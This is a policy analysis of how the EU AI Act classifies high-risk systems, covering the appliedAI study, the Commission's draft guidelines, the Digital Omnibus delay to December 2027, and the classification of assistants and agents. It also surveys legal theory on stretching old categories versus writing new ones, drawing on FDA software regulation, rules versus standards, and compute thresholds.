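appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The systems came from a public library and covered ten business functions, such as marketing, accounting and human resources. For each one, the researchers asked whether it was an AI system, whether the Act applied to it, whether the Act would ban it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. They worked from the drafts and positions that the EU institutions had produced in 2021 and 2022.

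| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

Between 18% and 58% of the sample would have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The share of unclear cases varied greatly by function. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were high-risk and one was unclear, while in accounting and finance seven of ten were unclear.

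The 40% figure is a poor estimate of the share of systems whose risk level is unclear under the final Act. The study did not account for the exceptions in Article 6(3), and some results were unclear partly because the systems lacked detailed descriptions, as the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges. Even in 2023, after talking to EU institutions, appliedAI thought most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk.

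The study is better evidence of which terms were unclear. For example, it was unclear whether a company that searches for money laundering because the law requires it acts "on behalf of" the police. Vendors also told appliedAI that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. If so, uncertainty was already delaying some purchases years before the duties were due to start, though appliedAI gave no figures on such delays.

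### What later guidance has settled

Under the European Commission's draft, an accounting firm that looks for suspicious payments to meet its own anti-money-laundering duties acts on its own behalf, so its software is not a high-risk law enforcement system. The draft also applies the employment rules to freelancers and platform workers, whatever their contracts call them.

Another problem was the meaning of "safety component", which legislators have since redefined. The term now covers software whose failure would endanger people's health or safety, but not software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. It therefore probably covers software that detects a failing brake, but not software that shortens the wait for a lift.

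appliedAI had also asked about predictive maintenance, in which software warns that a part is wearing out but may not belong to the machine it monitors. The draft says that detecting worn safety parts may be a safety function, according to Eglovitch. That helps with the word "safety" but leaves some doubt about when separate software is a component.

Whether employment software counts as high-risk can still depend on small differences in what it does. Software that writes a job description is exempt if a recruiter has already chosen the tasks and qualifications. If the software chooses the qualifications, the Commission considers it high-risk because those qualifications can determine who gets the job. The classification is less clear for software that suggests qualifications for a recruiter to edit.

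In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study of 628 German start-ups, the appliedAI Institute now calls the Act's categories "well defined" but says there is little evidence of how they work in practice. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, still describe applying the tiers as complex and say it requires legal, technical and industry expertise. Both can be right, since a definition that is clear to a specialist lawyer can still be too difficult for a small software firm to apply.

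### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission was consulting on how to classify high-risk systems by July 2025, as AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) shows. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Act required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission published only a draft on 19 May, three and a half months after that deadline.

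Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission then extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

Meanwhile, the EU was changing the deadline through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, common specifications or guidelines, with final dates after which the duties would apply anyway. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, instead made those final dates the fixed starting dates.

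The Council approved the law on 29 June 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) calls "the very last minute", and came into force three days later. Providers of hiring software therefore could not be certain that the August deadline no longer applied until about a week before that date.

| Rules | Original start | Start under the Digital Omnibus |
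|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products and safety components under Article 6(1) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The delay also affects which systems will ever have these duties. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament and Council postponed the original August 2026 cut-off by sixteen months, giving companies more time to launch hiring tools under the older, lighter rules. A frequently updated tool may lose this exemption fairly soon, since a new underlying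 model might well count as a significant change.

National authorities have had the power to enforce other parts of the Act since 2 August 2026, though some countries still had to set up an authority (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

### How much unclear categories contributed

Unclear categories probably explain only a small part of the postponement. Legislators could have delayed the duties only for systems that were hard to classify, but they gave the same sixteen-month delay to software that clearly ranks applicants.

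The EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on the proposed Omnibus on 20 January 2026, before the classification guidelines were due. The missed deadline therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, although the Commission may have known by then that the guidelines would be late. The postponement may also have made it easier to finish them slowly.

In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council mainly blame the late arrival of technical standards, other guidance and national authorities. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* identifies much the same problems. The standards tell providers how to meet duties that the Act states in general terms. Without them, a provider may know that its software must be accurate but not how to test this or what result would satisfy an authority.

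Providers can show that they comply without using the standards, but this costs more and gives them less certainty that an authority will agree. Late standards therefore made the original deadline more expensive to meet, but not impossible, and legislators decided that the extra cost wasn't justified.

That decision was partly about competitiveness. The preamble cites implementation costs in explaining the new dates, and it cites competitiveness in calling for standards that companies can use under several product laws. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a separate part of the Act, so that machinery law will contain the AI requirements from August 2028. This change was meant to remove overlapping duties rather than clarify a category, since manufacturers already knew that their products counted as machinery.

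Lobbying is harder to assess. The preamble refers to consultations with "stakeholders" but does not record who asked for what, and companies clearly stood to benefit from a later date. The arguments for clarity and for delay also overlapped. In her foreword to the appliedAI study, Judith Gerlach, then Bavaria's digital minister, complained that unclear classification was raising companies' costs and warned that Europe could become technologically dependent on China and the United States. A company could sincerely want clearer categories and also welcome the delay that unclear ones helped to justify.

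The new ban on sexual images took effect less than five months after legislators signed the law, which shows that they could act faster when they wanted to. The ban covers systems intended to make such images and systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produce them, so a provider cannot avoid it just by stating another purpose.

### Assistants and agents

A general-purpose assistant has no single intended purpose to compare with Annex III. Under the European Commission's draft, its classification depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider offers it for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the whole assistant is high-risk. One sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude hiring if the advertisements show a manager using the assistant to choose candidates.

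This is almost the reverse of medical device law, which normally doesn't cover a general chatbot unless its maker claims a medical purpose. The Commission has a good argument when a company advertises an assistant for "any task at work", because those tasks include ranking job applicants.

The argument is weaker when the company doesn't mention hiring, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies. The Commission gives weight to whether a high-risk use is "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", but it also says that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so a court might reject its reading.

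If the reading is accepted, most providers will probably exclude high-risk uses throughout their instructions and advertising. Suppose one does, and a bakery owner then pastes thirty CVs into its assistant and asks it to rank them. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help by supplying documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

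The baker could then be responsible for risk management and technical documentation for a model she cannot inspect. She is unlikely to know this, and no authority is likely to find out. It is also unclear whether one request legally changes an assistant's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The draft is clearer about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of linked actions. The European Commission treats connected parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Suppose one part of an agent extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third invites the ten closest matches to an interview. The part that extracts facts might be exempt on its own, but the agent as a whole is high-risk.

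This prevents a provider from dividing a scoring tool into harmless-looking pieces. It works less well when an employer asks a general-purpose agent to "fill this vacancy" and the agent ranks the applicants without being told to. Nobody designed the agent's parts for hiring, so its risk tier again depends on how the provider described it.

The Omnibus at least makes it clearer who supervises many of these products. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has the same role for AI systems that count as very large search engines, as ChatGPT now does.

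### Sparing harmless tools or inviting self-exemption

One argument for the exceptions is that Annex III covers so much. Without them, software that emails applicants to confirm receipt of their CVs could need the same risk management as software that rejects applicants. In a survey that appliedAI cites, many of the 113 participating AI start-ups rated the proposed requirements on data and risk management as difficult or very difficult. Companies that had to document email programs would have less money for testing scoring tools, and authorities would have more files to read.

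The Commission also interprets the exceptions narrowly. Many organisations had hoped to use them to avoid the high-risk tier, but the draft offers employers only limited relief, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

Exempt tools can still do harm. The interview scheduler in the Commission's example records whether a candidate needs a sign language interpreter, and losing that request could ruin the interview. The draft states that "certain risks might remain" but requires no separate assessment of them once a system meets an exception. This is reasonable for a scheduler, because the employer will usually notice the mistake and can arrange another interview.

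The stronger objection is that the provider decides how to classify its system, with no official check before sale. National authorities can later review the decision and order the provider to comply. But the draft describes fines for providers that misclassify a system "to circumvent" the rules, which suggests that an authority would have to show more than an honest mistake.

Registration should make these decisions easier to find, but the Omnibus weakened it. The provider still has to state in the EU's database which exception it relies on, but no longer has to summarize its reasons. An authority can ask for the full assessment, while a rejected applicant who looks up the software will see only which exception its provider claimed. Because the Omnibus postponed most of Article 6, the duty to document and register an exception also appears not to apply until December 2027.

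A provider can avoid the EU database by concluding that Annex III does not cover its software. Under the draft, software that displays a candidate's unaltered employment history may fall outside Annex III, while software that organises CVs into a searchable database falls inside but is exempt. Many products do both, so a cautious provider would claim the exemption and appear in the EU database. But a provider could also describe the same product as a display tool and leave no public record of its decision.

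## Stretching old categories or writing new ones

When a system fits no category well, a government can stretch an old category to cover it or write a new one. The EU wrote new categories for AI, but a provider may still be able to avoid them by how it describes its hiring software. Judge Conway in Florida stretched the old category "product" to cover part of a chatbot app. Lawyers were arguing about this choice long before chatbots, and much of the argument dates from the early internet.

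### The law of the horse

The best-known defence of old law is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk by US federal judge Easterbrook (1996). He pointed out that courts have decided many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about the law of contracts or injuries. He expected a separate law of computer networks to be just as shallow.

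He wanted lawyers to develop sound general law, in this case on intellectual property, and then apply it to networks. Part of his reason was that he thought lawyers' predictions about new technology were "highly likely to be false" and expected his own knowledge of the internet to be out of date within five years. Where the law was unclear, he wanted legislators to give somebody a clear, tradable right, so that private bargains could correct the legislators' mistakes.

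This works fairly well for copyright, because an author and a reader can agree on a price. It doesn't help a woman whose colleague uses an image generator to make a nude image from her photograph, because she has no agreement with him or the company. General law helped Megan Garcia, but only after her son had died. Her negligence claim could continue whether or not Character.AI counted as a product.

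### Hover cars in the park

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, agrees that existing law can often be applied to new technology. She recalls a Vermont justice of the peace, mocked by Oliver Wendell Holmes, who said he could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. But she finds four problems that recur whenever technology lets people do something new. The new activity may need a law of its own. It may be unclear which existing rule applies. A rule may cover activities unrelated to its purpose or fail to cover related ones. And the original reason for a rule may no longer hold.

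One of her examples of unclear rules is whether faulty medical software is a product or a service, which lawyers were asking long before Garcia sued. Another comes from Illinois, where courts had to decide whether a railway line was a public road or private property when trains injured animals. One decision treated the line as a public road and a later one treated it as private property, but the railway won both cases.

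Better drafting would have prevented some of these problems, but not all. Bennett Moses borrows an argument from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that any definition can become unclear when facts arise that its author never imagined. A council that bans vehicles from a park can decide in advance whether the ban covers bicycles and roller skates, but not whether it covers an invention nobody has thought of. The meaning of "mother" was clear until in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth.

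The park example also shows that even a clear rule can fail to serve its purpose. Suppose the council wanted peace and quiet. Its ban would still cover a silent car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but might not cover a noisy one that hovers above the grass.

Many legislators try to avoid such surprises with "technology-neutral" wording, which describes conduct without naming a technology. Bennett Moses thinks this wording can treat today's technologies fairly but cannot guarantee fair treatment of tomorrow's, so she trusts more in the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that can revise the law as circumstances change. The Online Safety Act is evidence for her view, because it defines services by function but still did not cover the images that people made privately with Grok. The Digital Services Act is a partial counterexample, because its definition of search engines was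 written before ChatGPT but is broad enough to cover ChatGPT's web search.

Sometimes a new law is plainly the better answer. When Bennett Moses wrote, US disability law protected workers ill with a genetic disease, but probably not healthy workers whose test results showed they might become ill. Stretching "disability" to cover them would have been difficult because the Supreme Court had read the word to mean a present impairment. Congress passed a separate law on genetic discrimination in 2008.

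### Which comparison wins

Courts and regulators usually stretch a category by analogy. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, argue that a good analogy depends on the traits that matter for the law being applied. Cars and wagons both have four wheels, which matters for a rule about axles but not for a speed limit.

In a 1916 case, a US court had to decide whether a law on the forfeiture of wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas also covered cars. The law's purpose, if it was to stop the liquor, was a reason to include cars, but the court followed the word "wagon" and decided that the law didn't cover them.

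A legal rule based on a bad analogy can last for decades. Two treaties from the 1930s required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships, which had to make sure a merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking it. A submarine has no room for passengers and cannot safely escort a ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rules in the Second World War, yet the treaties still bind the countries that signed them.

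Crootof and Ard also warn about how people phrase the question. Asking whether Uber is a taxi service or a data company implies that it must be one or the other, although it could have the duties of both. Asking whether any existing category fits suggests that a new law is needed. Each side tends to choose the question that helps it. The EU's debate over whether ChatGPT was a search engine or a platform also implied that it had to be one or the other, so Lorente and Gardhouse's suggestion that it was both deserved more attention than it seems to have received.

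### Firms that choose the grey area

Bennett Moses assumes that the inventors of railways and genetic tests were not trying to escape the law. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, including Uber, Airbnb, DraftKings and Tesla. These companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban", and mobilise their customers for political support. Slingshot AI used the last tactic on a small scale when it urged people in Illinois to write to their legislators about its app Ash.

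When a regulator waits for an unclear category to be clarified, firms that benefit from the uncertainty have time to sign up customers, and each new customer makes a ban harder. But firms that test a rule can also do some good by forcing a public debate about it, since the rule may turn out to be bad. Texas might never have reconsidered its ban on legal software if Parsons had not sold any.

Some firms end up in a grey area unintentionally. Biber and Light suggest in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* that regulators should by default be neutral between established firms and newcomers. This seems sensible because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Newcomers should have the same duties as their competitors for the same risk, and established firms should not be able to use an old licensing rule just to keep newcomers out.

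### The FDA's sixteen-year draft

In 1989 the FDA prepared its Draft Software Policy, which explained how it would decide whether software was a medical device and, if so, how to regulate it. As medical software multiplied and grew more complex, the agency concluded that the draft no longer dealt with all the issues. According to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the agency withdrew the draft in 2005 and had not issued an overarching software policy since.

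In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) uses this history to argue against tentative regulation. An agency that is unsure about a new technology often relies on what he calls "threats", such as guidance documents and warning letters, because they are easier to change than binding rules. He argues that these threats can become weak defaults, and that it then often takes a tragedy or another large failure to make the agency reconsider. He contrasts the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also began with threats about internet access but soon turned them into binding rules.

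Cortez was answering Wu (2011), who argues in *Agency Threats* that informal methods, such as threats, work best when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in a settled industry, and Cortez accepts them as a short-term measure, so they disagree mainly about whether an agency will notice when the short term is over. Brito (2014) raises a different objection, that agencies often use informal documents to avoid the reviews that hold them accountable.

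Cortez's comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two agencies. Even without a general policy, the FDA formally classified particular types of medical software. The FCC issued binding rules but still spent years in dispute over whether internet access was an "information service" or a "telecommunications service", and a federal appeals court rejected its latest choice in January 2025.

The case for waiting is strongest when an early rule would probably regulate the wrong thing. In *Fewer Faster Smarter*, Downes gives the example of drones that were already obsolete when the US aviation regulator approved them for testing. A detailed chatbot rule written in 2021 might have dealt mostly with scripted replies.

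Crootof and Ard reply that restrictions can also give regulators time to learn. A regulator can allow a technology only in controlled studies, or make developers hand over information, before its design and uses become fixed. They also point out that wrongly restricting a safe product is easier to correct than wrongly allowing a dangerous one, because the safe product's makers have the money and motive to complain, while the people harmed by a dangerous product may be scattered and unaware of each other. But restrictions can harm people too. The FDA's caution about irradiating food to kill bacteria may have led to deaths, and few people know that they fell ill because their food wasn't irradiated.

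Waiting therefore makes most sense when it has an end date. Cortez suggests that agencies experiment with such timing rules. An interim policy on therapy chatbots might expire after two years, forcing the FDA to renew it publicly or replace it.

The FDA did become more experimental. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes plans to postpone some checks until after products were on sale, use outside reviewers, and certify trustworthy firms so that they could launch some products with little or no review. The FDA ended its certification pilot in 2022 after concluding that the approach would need new legislation.

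### Rules before, standards after

Whether a government stretches an old category or writes a new one, it has to decide how precise to be. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content legislators settle before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or regulator settles afterwards. For example, "No companion chatbot may message a child after 10 p.m." is a rule, while "makers must take reasonable care of young users" is a standard.

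A rule takes more work to write than a standard because somebody has to study the problem first, but a standard takes more work to follow and apply because each firm has to guess what a judge will think. If thousands of firms face the same question every week, answering it once in advance takes less work overall, while a rare question may not be worth answering until it arises.

Kaplow also separates this choice from how detailed the law is. A rule can have as many exceptions as its drafters choose to write, so it doesn't have to be crude, as people often complain rules are. For example, the chatbot rule could allow messages about a medical emergency, which would make it fit its purpose better but take longer to read.

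New York's test of how much weight a hiring score carries is close to a rule. Colorado's "materially influence" is closer to a standard, though the attorney general's draft presumption would make its effect easier to predict. A standard is harder to evade through clever wording, but a small firm may learn only in court that it had a duty.

### Definitions by function and by scale

A functional definition attaches duties to what a system does, whatever its maker calls it. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine this way. The ChatGPT decision suggests that such a definition can cover a new product but may take a long time to apply.

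Makers can avoid a law by removing or separating the function that brings a system under it, as they can under the Online Safety Act. Legislators could instead cover all software that holds open-ended personal conversations. That would include companions for lonely adults, programs for practising Spanish and video game characters that chat with players. Legislators would need exceptions for the language programs and the games, and some makers of companions would then present their products as language programs to qualify.

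Duties based on capability or scale don't depend on a model's purpose, so they apply whether the model is used as a therapist or a search engine. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

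The evidence so far mainly shows that thresholds are easy to apply, as the user-number threshold was for ChatGPT. There is much less evidence that a computing threshold makes models safer.

A developer can also stop training just below the threshold, and better methods let later models do more with the same computing power. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable. This makes evasion harder but brings back some of the uncertainty. A small model can still encourage a lonely man's delusions, so thresholds work better for dangers that grow with a model's power or reach than for harms that depend on who is using it and for what.

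### Rulings, defaults, registers and new powers

The remaining tools leave the definition alone and change who decides, when they decide and what happens in the meantime.

With an advance ruling, a firm describes its product to the regulator and learns the product's category before selling it. Under US device law, anyone can ask the FDA which class and requirements apply to a product. The agency has 60 days to answer, but it doesn't treat the answer as a final decision. A separate procedure, also with a 60-day deadline, covers products that might be drugs or devices. If the FDA misses that deadline, the category the firm proposed normally becomes final.

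Evidence that such rulings save time is mostly indirect. The MHRA's examples of AI scribes worked like a ruling for a whole industry, but they came after more than a year of uncertainty, so a deadline for issuing rulings seems important. The main weakness of these rulings is that each covers only the product the firm described, so a firm can ask about a modest version and add features later. And a firm that benefits from the uncertainty will not ask for a ruling.

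A law can set default duties that apply until somebody settles the category. In the United States, a new type of medical device with no equivalent already on the market starts in Class III, the strictest class, and its maker can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class. The burden of uncertainty therefore falls on the maker, which is best able to supply evidence.

But makers have a strong incentive to find an equivalent. By Kim's count, nearly all AI devices reached the market by that route, so the strict default rarely applied to them. The default also doesn't cover software that doesn't qualify as a device. A milder default might work better for chatbots. Until a regulator decided what other duties applied, any maker whose chatbot holds personal conversations could be required to report serious incidents and refer suicidal users to a crisis line. These duties would be light enough that including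 the Spanish program by mistake would do little harm.

Another option is to make firms register any exemption they claim. The EU AI Act will require this for listed high-risk uses, but the requirement has not started, so there is no evidence of its effect yet. The nearest comparison is the inventory of AI in US federal agencies, which let Brookings find uses that had lost a stricter label.

Registration takes little effort, but a firm can write an empty explanation, or claim that its product was never in the category and so has no exemption to register. An authority would have to search the market for unregistered products as well as read the register.

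Legislators can also let ministers or officials add categories later, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk uses. Britain's new power over chatbots shows that creating such a power can take less time than using it. The main drawback is weaker parliamentary control, but a government can also present the power as if it had already solved the problem.

An explicit power is still safer than an agency's attempt to stretch an old law. The FDA tried to extend its oversight of medical devices to tests that laboratories develop for their own use. A federal court in Texas threw out the rule and the agency decided not to appeal, as Medtech Insight's *Draft Guidance Offers Clarity On 510(k) Need for Software Modifications* notes.

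### Categories that cover too much

All these tools could also burden software that needs no oversight. Crootof and Ard give an example from the early internet, when American courts stretched an old rule against interfering with other people's belongings to cover spam email. The same reasoning created liability for useful programs that collect information from websites, and for emails that weren't advertising anything.

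Excessive duties do measurable harm. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device but not others. In the affected types, new technologies increased in number and quality, more firms entered the market, and procedures using the devices became cheaper. Innovation increased most among small firms and those with little experience of regulation.

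The study covers established types of device, which regulators already understood fairly well, so it is weaker evidence for relaxing the rules on an unfamiliar chatbot. It does suggest that overly broad definitions are likely to hurt small firms most. A large company can pay lawyers to show that its calendar app isn't making hiring decisions, while a firm of four people may drop the feature.

Duplicate duties can be a problem even when every category is correct. A factory robot is a machine and often also an AI system, so two laws might each require a risk assessment of the same arm. The EU responded by putting the AI requirements for machinery into machinery law. Legislators can also let one set of tests and documents count under both laws, as long as it covers the risks each law addresses. The manufacturer would then need to test only once that the arm stops when somebody walks into it,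 but that test will not show whether the robot's camera recognises a worker in a wheelchair.
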